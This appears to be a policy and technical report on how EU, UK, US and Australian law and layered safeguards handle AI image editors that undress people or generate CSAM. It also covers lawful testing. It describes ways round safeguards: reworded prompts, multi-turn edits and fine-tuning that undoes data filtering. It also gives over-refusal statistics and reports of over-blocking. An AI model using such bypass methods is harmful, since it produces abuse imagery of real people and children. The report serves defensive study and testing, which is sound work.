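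The duty to assess a function before launch makes safety by design a legal requirement. It covers more than Article 5 of the AI Act, because illegal content includes fraud and terrorist material as well as sexual images. But the duty is to assess and mitigate risk, so a platform that identified the risk and took reasonable steps can comply even if the feature sometimes produces criminal output.

Legislators drafted the DSA for platforms that store and spread what their users provide. A chatbot's answer does not fit that description well, because the user supplies only a request and the company's own system writes the reply. However, Article 34 covers the service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". This wording makes it difficult to argue that a tool like Grok on X is a separate service reachable from the platform, although the argument is stronger where a different company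 runs the chatbot. A chatbot that answers in public threads and edits pictures already posted there clearly affects how illegal content spreads on the platform. The risk assessment therefore has to cover it, even if lawyers disagree about who is legally the author of the reply. The case for covering a private chat in a side panel is weaker, and it fails for a stand-alone app unless the app is large enough and of the right type to qualify by itself.

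The 2026 regulation supports the broader view. Recital 32 describes the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit duties as the "first point of entry" for examining an AI system embedded in a very large platform, which presupposes that the platform's risk assessment covers the embedded system. But the recital does not settle the question, because it belongs to a different law and does not amend the DSA.

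Under the same recital, authorities may use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If a platform admitted in its risk report that its image editor had a known weakness, the officials enforcing the AI Act could not rely on that admission without the platform's permission. They would have to establish the weakness again, using their own powers or evidence from someone else. This restriction would not apply to an outside prompting test.

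Some critics see deeper flaws in the EU's approach. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a study of deepfake pornography depicting members of the European Parliament, found that about one in six women members appeared in such material or had their names associated with it. It argues that EU rules apply only after the harm is done, rely on victims to find and report the images, and place their strongest duties on the largest platforms, although most of the material is on small sites, often offshore. It also points out that EU law sets no fixed deadline for removal, while the United States and the United Kingdom now require it within 48 hours.

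The criticism is persuasive for the small websites in the study, which have no systemic-risk duties. It applies less well to a built-in feature, because a network the size of X is subject to the DSA's strongest duties, which begin before launch, and Article 5 now regulates the tool itself. The missing deadline still affects features that publish automatically, because their images are public immediately.

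### The UK Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 regulates services according to how people use them. Its most important category is the user-to-user service, where users can encounter what others have posted. Search services have similar duties. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act.

A user-to-user service must assess the risk that people will encounter illegal content on it or use it to commit certain serious offences. Before making a significant change to its design or operation, it must also assess that change. Adding a tool that lets anyone alter anyone else's picture would likely count as a significant change. The service must then take proportionate measures to prevent users from encountering the most serious kinds of illegal content, which include CSAM, intimate image abuse, terrorism and fraud, and to minimise the time such content stays up. Ofcom publishes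 codes of practice, and a company that follows the recommended measures counts as complying with the corresponding duty. This gives providers more certainty than the EU's safeguards test does, but only for measures in the codes.

The Act counts something as user-generated even if the user made it with an automated tool. An image that Grok posts at a user's request in a public thread is therefore part of what X must deal with. The difficulty starts when nobody else is present. In Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026), published on 3 February, the regulator explained that the Act does not cover a chatbot at all if it meets three conditions:

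- people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users;
- it does not search multiple websites or databases when it answers;
- it cannot generate pornographic content.

Much of a chatbot's output is outside the Act's scope, even when the chatbot itself is covered. Pictures and videos that it creates without searching the internet are generally outside scope unless they are pornographic or users can share them with other users of the chatbot. If they are pornographic, the provider must use effective age checks to keep children from accessing them, but this duty does not protect the adult shown in the picture.

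Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January 2026 but said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the stand-alone Grok service. For that service, it could only consider whether xAI had complied with the age-check rules. The same prompt could produce the same illegal image on either service, but Ofcom could pursue its creation only on X. A user who created such an image would commit the same offence on both.

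The reach of the three laws over Grok's surfaces shows how much depends on where a tester sends a request:

| Surface | EU AI Act, Article 5 | DSA risk duties | UK illegal content duties, as Ofcom described them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reply on X | Applies | Apply | Apply |
| Private chat inside X | Applies | Probably apply, as part of the platform's design | Depend mainly on whether users can share the image with each other |
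| Stand-alone app or website | Applies | Do not apply, unless the service itself qualifies | Generally do not apply to images made without a web search |

### What the UK has changed since

The government promised to close what it called a loophole and make all chatbot providers follow the illegal content duties (Tech Policy Press, *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*). On 18 March 2026 the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act instead (RPC, *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*). In April the House of Commons rejected proposals to criminalise the developers of harmful chatbots (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*).

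The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April. According to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026), companies must remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of being notified and prevent people from uploading them again. The Act leaves rules on chatbots to the minister, who may amend the Online Safety Act to deal with "illegal AI-generated content" and the use of AI services. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* describes these as internet services that can produce AI-generated material in whole or in part. That wording is wide enough to cover a tool inside a larger product as well as a separate chatbot.

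A power to make rules does not bind providers until the minister uses it. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* expected the government to use it through secondary legislation, drawing also on the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act passed the same month. Until those regulations take effect, Ofcom's three conditions still set the limit of what the Online Safety Act covers, so anyone testing a private chatbot in the UK needs to check which regulations were in force on the day of the test.

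When the government announced the plan to extend the existing Act, Lauro Fava, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said that chatbots would probably need tailored rules, which would complicate legislation that was already too prescriptive. Duties based on finding and removing posts do need some adapting for a tool that has no posts. The closest equivalent would be a duty to stop the tool from generating the image, as Article 5 already requires in the EU.

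### Australia and the United States

Australia combines broad expectations with enforceable codes. Under the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations, as amended in 2024, a service that offers generative AI should take reasonable steps to build safety into its design and to proactively minimise the extent to which people can use the AI to produce unlawful or harmful material. eSafety can compel a company to report on how it meets these expectations, but cannot fine it merely for falling short of them.

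Binding industry codes and standards under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 require services to act against CSAM and pro-terror material, among other things. A standard in force since December 2024 has specific provisions for generative AI services that carry a high risk of producing such material. Breaches can lead to civil penalties of up to A$49.5 million. These duties apply to a narrower range of content and services than Australia's general expectation, which covers almost any built-in feature.

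In the United States, the Take It Down Act requires platforms that mainly host user-generated content to remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The duty has applied since May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it. The Act does not regulate the tools that generate these images, so a company could remove every reported image on time while its own tool kept producing new ones.

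State laws on the tools themselves differ widely. Texas's AI governance statute, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or distributing a system with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM or unlawful sexual deepfakes. This resembles the first branch of the EU prohibition but has no equivalent of the second, and no one develops a general-purpose image editor with that sole intent. Minnesota's suspended law is much broader and forbids operators to let users nudify images at all.

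### A standard without a pass mark

No known filter stops every attempt. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) made this point in *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief from the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, while EU legislators were still negotiating the ban. They wrote that users share new ways round safeguards in online forums, and that it is virtually impossible to guarantee that nobody will succeed. Making a provider liable for every conceivable use would therefore be a serious problem.

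They still supported the ban, and proposed limiting liability to companies that had failed to install adequate safeguards or to act on misuse. A system whose safeguards take considerable effort to bypass should stay lawful. If another company removes a model's safeguards, that company should be liable for the result, not the original developer. In return, safeguards should be as stringent as possible, companies should test them regularly, and users should be able to report weaknesses.

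The final text follows much of this plan, with two differences that matter for built-in features. AlgorithmWatch wanted any app that edits images of real people to obtain their consent, except for art and satire. EU legislators expect a consent mechanism only in systems intended for intimate material, so an ordinary photo editor does not need one.

The other difference concerns effort. A user who spends an evening rewording a request has made a considerable effort but no technical modification. Under AlgorithmWatch's wording, the provider would probably be excused, while under Article 5 the outcome depends on whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen that kind of circumvention. Once the successful prompt is public, other users can copy it in seconds, so a safeguard that was adequate may become inadequate within days. The duty to correct misuse is meant for this situation.

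Another complaint is that the ban, like the 2024 pledge, sets no permitted failure rate or minimum amount of testing. A provider that finds one forbidden image in every thousand attempts cannot tell from either text whether it may launch. It may find out only after a public scandal, from an authority that can fine it 7 per cent of its turnover. The vagueness can also hurt victims, because a company with a poor record can argue that its measures were adequate.

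Defenders of the rule can reply that it requires reasonable care, not perfection, and that courts routinely apply such standards in cases about dangerous products and professional negligence. Under Recital 14, providers of systems not intended for such material need only take "reasonable and adequate" measures.

A single maximum failure rate would also be a poor rule. If users make a million forbidden requests a month, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent produces a thousand images, while the same rate on a little-used feature might produce one. A single limit would also treat a sexual image of a child the same as one of an adult, and it would become too lenient as filters improved.

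The reply deals well with the fear that providers would be liable for every successful trick. It is less convincing on the lack of a pass mark, because "reasonable" does not tell a company what to measure or when to stop. The legal text is also inconsistent. Article 5 refers to safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, while recital 12 accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. EU courts use recitals to interpret unclear provisions but do not let them override the operative text, so an authority could insist on "reliably prevent" even though a provider would cite the recital.

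The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Guidelines could reduce the uncertainty, for example by describing how a provider should demonstrate adequacy, but they would not remove it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the older prohibitions in Article 5 are non-binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say on what the law means, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* acknowledges. Until the court rules, a provider's strongest evidence is likely to be a dated record of the threshold it chose before testing, the result, and how quickly it fixed what it found.

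## Building the safeguards, layer by layer

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague to a platform's image editor and asks for a version without clothes. The provider has several chances to intervene before a picture appears, and a few more afterwards. The first came months earlier, when the provider chose its model's training data.

### Cleaning the training data

An image model learns what things look like from millions or billions of captioned pictures, so it should struggle to draw what those pictures did not contain. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites an early study of DeepNude, a nudification app from 2019. The app could not undress men because its developers had trained it only on images of women.

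Large developers now filter their training data. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, the company removes pornographic and violent material, and anything that breaks CSAM laws, case by case. Because models can combine things they learned separately, Thorn recommends that developers of open models keep depictions of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether removing children from the training data stops a model from generating CSAM. They could not lawfully try to generate CSAM, so they used a child wearing glasses as a stand-in, because glasses, like nudity, change how recognisable a person is.

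They first had to find the pictures of children, so they compared more than 20 automated methods. The best one found 93.9 per cent of these pictures, but it also wrongly flagged 35 per cent of the pictures without children. Missing 6 per cent of the pictures of children would leave millions of them in a dataset of billions of images.

The team then trained image models from scratch on two datasets, one with 2.3 million pictures and the other with 34.3 million. For each dataset, they trained one model on all the images and another after an automated filter had removed about 27 per cent of them, and paid raters judged the results. Someone using a varied set of plain prompts needed 12 attempts with the filtered model for the smaller dataset, or 9 with the one for the larger, to have a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one image of a child wearing glasses. A program that automatically improved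 the prompts cut these numbers to 9 and 7. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, so needing 12 attempts means r is between 22 and 24 per cent.

Filtering raised the average apparent age of the children in the images to about 15, from under 8 in the unfiltered models. That may make a model less attractive to some offenders, but a sexual image of a 15-year-old is still CSAM.

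Anyone who could download the model could undo most of the protection. The researchers further trained the filtered models on 1,000 pictures of children, which took 16 minutes on one graphics processor. The filtered models then needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones. Even a perfect filter would not have prevented this. To simulate one, the team used a model that predated a particular Pokémon character and could not draw it. After further training on 200 pictures of the character, the model drew it wearing glasses in 87 of 100 test images.

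Users of a built-in feature cannot retrain the model, so the relevant figure for them is the 7 to 12 attempts. That figure may overstate the protection in an image editor, because the uploaded photograph supplies the person's appearance and the model does not have to generate a child from its training alone. The study did not test editing, but when it adapted models to particular children using eight photographs of each, filtering made no detectable difference to the results.

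The experiment has other limits. Its models were small by commercial standards, and Creţu and colleagues expect larger datasets to make a filtered concept easier to generate. Pictures of glasses involve faces, while CSAM may show only a body. The team also tested filtering alone, although a company running a closed model would normally combine it with other safeguards.

Filtering also makes some results worse for lawful users. The filtered model had more difficulty drawing playgrounds on one dataset, and it drew mothers as older women on both. A provider could go further and remove all people from the training data. Researchers at OpenAI once trained a model that way and could not get it to draw people at all, which would make it useless in a photo editor.

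### Refusal training and system instructions

In many built-in features, a user's request first reaches a language model that decides whether to start the image generator. Refusal training uses examples to teach this model to decline certain requests. System instructions are text the company adds to every conversation, such as a rule against undressing people in photographs. The company can rewrite an instruction within minutes when a new kind of misuse appears, while retraining takes much longer. Both safeguards depend on the model recognising what the user wants, so they can fail when the wording hides it.

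OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives figures on how much refusals add to other safeguards. A system card is a developer's description of a model's risks, safeguards and test results. OpenAI ran three sets of prompts through ChatGPT's image tool, first with only the filters on requests and finished images, and then with the chat model's refusals as well. The table converts OpenAI's scores into failures.

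| Prompts | Forbidden output, filters only | Forbidden output, with refusals | Permitted requests refused, filters only | Permitted requests refused, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by outside red-teamers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Generated automatically | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Based on real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the red-teamers' prompts, refusals removed about a third of the remaining failures but more than doubled the number of permitted requests that users could not complete. On the real-world scenarios, wrongful refusals rose by only 0.3 percentage points, but the gain in safety was equally small. Red-teamers write requests close to the limit of what is allowed, so a model has more chances both to refuse permitted requests and to fulfil prohibited ones. A company that quotes only one of these rows could make the same safeguard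 appear to add many wrongful refusals or very few.

A model can also learn to turn a forbidden request into an acceptable picture instead of refusing it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) compares the standard version of its image tool with a "thinking" mode trained to do this. On prompts designed to produce violations, 22.0 per cent of the standard version's images broke the rules before filtering, against 6.7 per cent in thinking mode. Lawful users may find such a model less frustrating than one that refuses, but they may get a picture they did not ask for.

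### Checking the request and the photograph

An input filter examines the request before the generator starts. The simplest kind looks for words on a list. It is fast, takes little computing power, and catches people who ask openly for what they want. But it can also match unrelated words. When Creţu and colleagues searched captions for terms meaning "child", a search for "brat" also matched "celebration".

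Word lists have become less useful as image models have got better at understanding language. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, compared two older-style image generators with five newer models that combine language and image generation. They switched off all external filters and produced 82,880 images from 1,184 prompts. On a set of long, descriptive prompts, the older-style models produced unsafe images 20 and 28 per cent of the time, and the worst of the newer models did so 61 per cent of the time. When the researchers translated those prompts into Chinese, the older-style models produced no unsafe images because they did not understand the request, but the worst of the newer models still produced them about 24 per cent of the time.

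The older models often returned garbled pictures, which the test's classifier counted as safe, so the newer models were not necessarily trained with less care. A provider that upgrades its model may therefore lose a protection it didn't know it had, and an English word list will not replace it. Companies now use language models to judge what a request means, which works better than a word list on indirect wording but takes more computing time.

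Uploaded photographs need their own checks. A company can compare them with hashes, which are digital fingerprints of abuse images that investigators have already identified. Hash matching rarely flags an innocent image, but it cannot detect new abuse images. In OpenAI's 2025 system, one classifier checked for unknown CSAM, and another sorted uploads into three groups: photorealistic child, photorealistic adult, and no photorealistic person.

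OpenAI tested the sorting classifier on nearly 4,000 images. It identified 97 per cent of the photorealistic images of children, but a fifth of the images it labelled as children were something else. It correctly labelled only 78 per cent of the photorealistic images of adults. OpenAI had tuned the classifier to treat doubtful cases as children, and at launch did not allow edits to photorealistic images of children. This was sensible for preventing CSAM, but it also meant that a parent could not remove a stranger from the background of a family photograph, and that some young-looking adults could not edit pictures of themselves.

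No check on the photograph can establish consent. The colleague in the example is obviously a real adult, but so are most people in the pictures that users edit for good reasons. A provider can avoid the problem by refusing photographs of real people. OpenAI restricted uploads showing a photorealistic person, along with all video uploads, when it launched its video generator Sora 2, according to the *Sora 2* card. A photo editor on a social network would hardly be useful with that restriction, so it has to judge the requested change.

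### Checking the finished image

If the request gets this far, the generator produces an image, and an output filter examines it before the user sees it. The filter can catch a forbidden image however the user worded the request, even if an innocent request produced it by accident. It fails on borderline images, such as those with sheer fabric or a person of uncertain age, and on images unlike those in its training data. It also adds a delay, and the company pays to generate images that the filter then blocks.

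OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* shows how much safety can depend on blocking. Among prompts designed to produce sexual violations, the main model made a safe image 10.4 per cent of the time. The safeguards blocked 89.1 per cent, and 0.52 per cent ended with a forbidden image that the user would have seen. For violence and gore, 83.1 per cent of prompts ended in a safe image and 16.3 per cent in a block. If the blocking layers failed, sexual prompts would produce forbidden images far more often than violent ones would.

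OpenAI's reported drop from 2.07 per cent for the previous model to 0.52 per cent should be read with caution, because it may rest on only a few images. The percentages fit a sample of about 193 sexual prompts, which would mean one forbidden image instead of four. OpenAI notes that none of the changes in forbidden images shown was statistically significant. It also warns that its automatic labels may contain errors and that the results apply to a fixed set of prompts. The highest rate, 2.86 per cent, was for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing.

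Google also filters both requests and finished images, and Google Cloud lists "celebrity or child" among the categories it checks at both points. Its published results are harder to use. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which covers a general model and not the image generator, reports safety as a change from the previous version, such as 0.10 or 0.33 per cent. These figures show that little changed, but not how often either version failed.

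### Edits in several steps

A filter that examines one message at a time misses harm that develops over a conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation* promotes the ability to build on earlier images and text, and Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro)* page advertises editing over several turns. Most people use this to correct a background or try another colour. But a user can also make a series of small changes, each of which looks acceptable beside the previous image, and end up with something very different from the original photograph.

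An output filter should still stop the last image if it shows nudity. Filtering is harder when the rule depends on who is in the picture. If a platform allows nude images of fictional adults, a filter that receives only the latest image cannot tell whether the person is fictional or someone whose photograph the user uploaded six messages earlier. The provider has to keep the original photograph with the conversation and compare each generated image with it.

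Text and images can also be harmless separately but harmful together. A request for a swimwear picture is ordinary when it accompanies a catalogue photograph of an adult model, but it may be a request for criminal material when it accompanies a photograph of a schoolchild. A text filter would pass the request, and an image filter would pass the photograph. The newest OpenAI card describes analysing uploads and prompts together to detect malicious edits.

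Examining whole conversations takes more computing power and requires the company to hold private pictures for longer. It can also create false alarms, for example when a clothing designer spends an afternoon editing underwear advertisements. These are reasons to limit how long the company keeps the data and who can see it, but they don't justify judging each message in isolation.

### Limits, accounts and reports

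Usage limits reduce the number of attempts a user can make. If 0.5 per cent of forbidden requests succeed, a user who can make ten has about a 5 per cent chance of getting at least one forbidden image, while someone who can make 600 has about a 95 per cent chance. These figures assume every attempt has the same chance of success, and a user who learns from each refusal will do better. People can also get around a limit by opening more accounts. A low limit mainly inconveniences professionals who generate many versions of an image.

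Account monitoring can detect patterns, such as repeated blocked requests about the same person, and so identify someone who keeps trying but has never succeeded. When OpenAI confirms that an upload matches known CSAM, it rejects the file, bans the account and reports the case to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. A wrongful ban or report harms a user far more than a wrongful refusal. Thorn recommends human involvement in these decisions and an accessible way to appeal. It also suggests requiring users to log in for high-risk uses, because knowing who made an image helps the police.

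Reports from users and victims are the last safeguard and can reveal failures that the company did not anticipate. Thorn advises providers to put a reporting button in the application. After a report, the provider can remove the image and block the request that produced it, along with close variants. But the colleague in the photograph may never learn of an image that stays in a private chat, and so may never report it.

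The newest OpenAI tool adds standard metadata and Google DeepMind's invisible watermark to its images to help others trace them, though Thorn warns that people may try to remove such marks.

### Multiplying the failures

Because the layers act in sequence, a weak one can still contribute. Suppose users send a million abusive requests. Refusal training lets 5 per cent through, which leaves 50,000. The output filter misses 10 per cent of those, so 5,000 forbidden images reach users. That is 0.5 per cent of the original requests.

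The calculation is correct only if the filter's 10 per cent miss rate holds for the requests that got past refusal training. Companies often test a filter on a general collection of forbidden images, which may be easier to catch. If both layers learned from similar examples, they may fail on the same requests. A filter that misses 10 per cent of the general collection might then miss 30 per cent of what the first layer let through, and 15,000 images would reach users. At worst, the filter would miss all 50,000.

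According to the OpenAI card for Images 2.0, the standard version produced 685 images that broke the rules. The check on the request would have missed 22.8 per cent of them, and the check on the image 12.7 per cent. If the errors had been independent, both checks would have missed 2.9 per cent, or about 20 images. In fact they missed 27, or 3.9 per cent. The correlation between their errors raised the number of failures by roughly a third, a noticeable increase but far from the worst case.

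In thinking mode, the errors were almost independent, but the filters performed much worse on the remaining forbidden images. Together they missed 12.5 per cent of them, perhaps because the model had already dealt with the easier requests. Undetected forbidden images made up 0.9 per cent of all images in standard mode and 0.8 per cent in thinking mode, so a large improvement in the model made little difference to what would have reached users. A provider that replaces its model also cannot assume that a filter's detection rate will stay the same.

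A provider can make its layers less likely to fail together by having them examine different evidence, such as the prompt, the uploaded photograph and the finished image, and by training them on different examples. It should also test the whole feature from request to result, because testing each layer separately doesn't measure how often the layers fail on the same request.

### What the filters cost everyone else

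Suppose the million abusive requests are among 100 million in total, and the other 99 million are harmless. A filter that wrongly blocks only 1 per cent of harmless requests blocks 990,000 of them. In the example with 5,000 failures, the safeguards block 995,000 abusive requests, so about half of all blocked requests are harmless. If abuse is rarer, that share is larger.

Adding a layer reduces the number of forbidden images that get through, but it nearly always increases wrongful refusals. If two filters each block 1 per cent of harmless requests and make their mistakes independently, together they block about 1.97 million of the 99 million harmless requests. A provider should therefore not ban people automatically after one blocked request.

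The mistakes also fall more heavily on some users than others. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a discussion on Google's developer forum named after one of its image models, users complained that the filters made the model unusable for legitimate swimwear and lingerie advertising. One developer said the filters blocked a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle. In another discussion, *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, users complained about blocked sleepwear and described problems with a virtual fitting room. These complaints show which trades encounter over-blocking, though not how common it is.

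In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's head of model behaviour described a move away from "blanket refusals" towards narrower rules aimed at real-world harm. For example, the company's earlier image tools tried to block every picture of a public figure. The 2025 version allowed pictures of adult public figures, subject to rules on matters such as erotic content, and let those people opt out. Narrower rules give lawful users more freedom, including for satire, but safety then depends on the filters judging each picture correctly.

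A provider can partly ease this tension by setting different thresholds for different harms. It might accept many false alarms to catch CSAM, but far fewer for mild violence in a fictional scene. It can also send doubtful cases from the quick filter to a slower, more accurate check.

### Region blocks, paywalls and warnings

Some measures limit who can use a feature without changing its output. In January 2026, X applied two of them to Grok, restricting its image tools based on payment and location.

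A region block withholds a function from people who appear to be in a particular country. It reduces local use and may help the company comply with that country's law. It can be reasonable where laws differ, as they do on some images of adults. But the block depends on the user's location rather than the victim's, so someone abroad can still undress a photograph of a person in the blocked country and publish the result where her neighbours can see it. A local user can also disguise their location with a virtual private network.

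A paywall probably reduces abuse sharply at first, because most people use free versions and casual abusers may not bother to pay. Payment details also make users easier to trace. However, the failure rate for paying users stays the same. If the feature produced forbidden images in 5 per cent of abusive requests before the change, it will still do so for subscribers, and the company will now earn money from them. The paywall also excludes lawful users who cannot pay, and it is nearly pointless if people can still use the feature for free through another app or website.

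Warnings are the easiest measure to add and probably the weakest. A message that an edit may be illegal could stop someone who is acting on impulse or doesn't know the law, and it delays lawful users by a few seconds. It won't stop a person who clicks through. Thorn rates warning messages and bans in the terms of use as "incremental" measures, and detection in requests and outputs as "significant".

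A company can introduce all three quickly, so they can be useful for a few days while engineers repair a filter. To find out whether the repair has worked, someone has to send the same requests from an account that still has access, because a paywall or region block can reduce the number of forbidden images even if the filter still fails.

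## Testing without breaking the law

To test whether an image editor undresses adults, a tester can photograph a volunteer, send the request and look at the result. If a tester uses the same method for CSAM and the safeguards fail, the tester has an illegal image and may have committed the offence of making it. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images, reports in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that testers risked an offence even if they created criminal imagery inadvertently. A refusal does not fully protect a tester either, because attempting to make CSAM is a crime in England and the United States.

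The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) states that companies were "legally blocked" from testing for CSAM, extreme pornography or NCII, or faced "significant legal risk" if they did, so developers could not tell when a safeguard had failed or whether a repair had worked. A provider may therefore know more about how its filters handle images of lingerie than how they handle sexual images of children.

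### The United Kingdom's authorised testers

The UK has legislated for authorised testing, although probably no one can use the scheme yet. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the government make regulations creating defences for people whom a minister has authorised to test technology. It covers testing whether an ordinary tool can create prohibited material, so it includes a platform's built-in features.

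Section 112 lists the offences to which a defence could apply, including making, distributing and possessing indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography, and creating, requesting or sharing intimate images of adults without consent. The original plan concerned only tools for generating CSAM. Hanson (2025) announced the extension to extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. The list contains no fraud or terrorism offences, so someone testing whether a chatbot supplies information useful to terrorists would still need a reasonable excuse under the existing law.

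Both sections came into force on 29 June 2026, but this only gave ministers the power to act. A tester has no new defence until regulations exist and a minister has authorised that tester. Under section 252 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, both Houses of Parliament must approve the draft regulations before they are made. The government does not appear to have made any regulations or named an authorised tester by early December 2026. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentioned AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as candidates, and according to the memorandum, a minister could also authorise officials.

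English law already has a defence for someone who needed to make an indecent image of a child to prevent, detect or investigate crime. But the defendant has to prove that necessity, and the memorandum suggests that the government did not expect developers to rely on the defence. Since 29 June, an organisation has also generally been liable for an offence that a senior manager commits while acting within the scope of their authority. A head of safety who ordered an unauthorised CSAM test could therefore make the company liable.

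A minister told the House of Lords that authorisation would be "subject to rigorous conditions", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The regulations may allow ministers to suspend or withdraw an authorisation and charge fees, and may make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. Individual authorisations need no vote in Parliament because, the government says, the list of testers may change and a delay could leave a gap in testing.

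The scheme permits testing but does not require it. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the reform but said testing should be mandatory. Her objection is strong, because a company that would prefer not to know its failure rate can choose not to apply. Ministers also choose the testers, so an academic critic of a platform has no right to join them.

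### The European Union's "without right" defence

Recital 13 of the European Union's 2026 regulation says the AI Act's prohibition on CSAM should not prevent the use of a system where a "without right" defence applies under national law. The phrase comes from the 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, under which member states' duty to punish the listed conduct applies only when a person commits it without right. Member states can therefore provide defences, for example for police work or scientific purposes.

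The recital includes "legitimate" red-teaming and evaluation to assess whether a system complies with the prohibition, but it does not create a defence in any country's criminal code. According to Recital 15, national prosecutors can still act under other laws. A tester in one member state might therefore have a defence that a colleague running the same test in another lacks, so both need advice on their own country's law before they start.

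To rely on its safeguards under Article 5, a provider must show that they reduce the likelihood of CSAM. But in a country with no legal defence for testers, it must show this without ever getting its tools to produce any.

The recital does not mention testing for NCII. A university or company that tests a feature professionally is probably a deployer, and the Act forbids deployers from using a system for the purpose of generating such material. Explicit consent from the person photographed solves this problem, because the resulting image is then consensual.

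### The United States and the proposed safe harbour

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, has argued for a change in federal law. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reported on Stanford research recommending that Congress create a safe harbour that would protect companies from prosecution when they test their models for CSAM. In a New York Times article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, Pfefferkorn wrote that current law does not properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, and that this frightens companies away from testing. Meta similarly told Thorn that federal law limited what it could test.

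Pfefferkorn compares the situation with computer security. According to Newser, she noted that the Justice Department protected good-faith security researchers only in 2022, after major attacks by Russian hackers. That protection was a policy on when to prosecute and did not change the hacking statute. A similar policy for AI testing would be quicker to adopt than a statute, but a later administration could withdraw it.

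Federal law contains a narrow defence for possession. It applies to someone who had fewer than three images and promptly, in good faith, either took reasonable steps to destroy them or reported them to the police and gave the police access. The person must not have let anyone else see or keep them. This defence may help someone who comes across an illegal image, but a test programme cannot rely on it, because it does not cover producing images and a test with a thousand requests could exceed the limit within minutes.

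The case against a broad exemption is serious. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt write in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that CSAM does harm as soon as someone creates it, whereas other synthetic content does harm only when someone shares it. On that view, even a well-run test that produces CSAM does some of the harm it is meant to prevent. An exemption open to anyone who claimed to be testing would also give offenders an excuse. These are reasons to restrict who may test and what happens to the images afterwards, but they don't justify leaving a feature untested when millions of people can use it.

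### What lawful substitutes can establish

**Testing refusals without generating images.** A provider can disconnect the image generator and record whether the language model would have forwarded each request to it. Because no image can result and the tester does not intend one, a charge of attempt is much harder to sustain. If the model would have forwarded 30 of 1,000 requests, at most 3 per cent could have produced a forbidden image, because later safeguards can only block requests. The test does not show how many of the 30 would have produced one. It also misses innocent requests that produce illegal images by accident. An outsider cannot disconnect the generator in a live product, so this method needs the provider's cooperation.

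Testers can check separately whether a model produces nude adults and whether it produces realistic, fully clothed children in ordinary settings. A model that does both may be able to combine them, but these tests do not show whether the safeguards would stop the combination. The result is more reassuring if the model cannot produce nudity even after determined attempts. Testers can also use a harmless stand-in, such as the glasses in the study by Creţu and colleagues, but the results apply to abuse imagery only if the two behave alike.

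Providers can also test individual safeguards with harmless material. They can add the hashes of innocent pictures to a copy of the hash list and see whether the system blocks those pictures. They can test an age classifier on lawful photographs, as OpenAI did. Neither test shows how often a filter recognises new abuse images.

**Using adult subjects.** A tester can send the same request an abuser would, using a photograph of a consenting adult. The feature usually cannot detect consent, so if it undresses the volunteer, it would probably also undress someone who had not agreed. This makes the test the best substitute for creating actual non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). It is weaker evidence of how the feature treats images of children, because a provider may apply stricter checks when a photograph appears to show a child. But if the feature readily undresses adults, those imperfect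 age checks may be the only protection children have.

Using a synthetic adult avoids exposing a real person, but a platform may treat AI-generated faces differently from camera photographs. A synthetic person also has no real age, so a court can judge only by appearance. Testers should therefore choose faces, real or synthetic, that look well over 18. The edit can make someone look younger, and a sexual image of an apparent child may be illegal even if the volunteer is 40.

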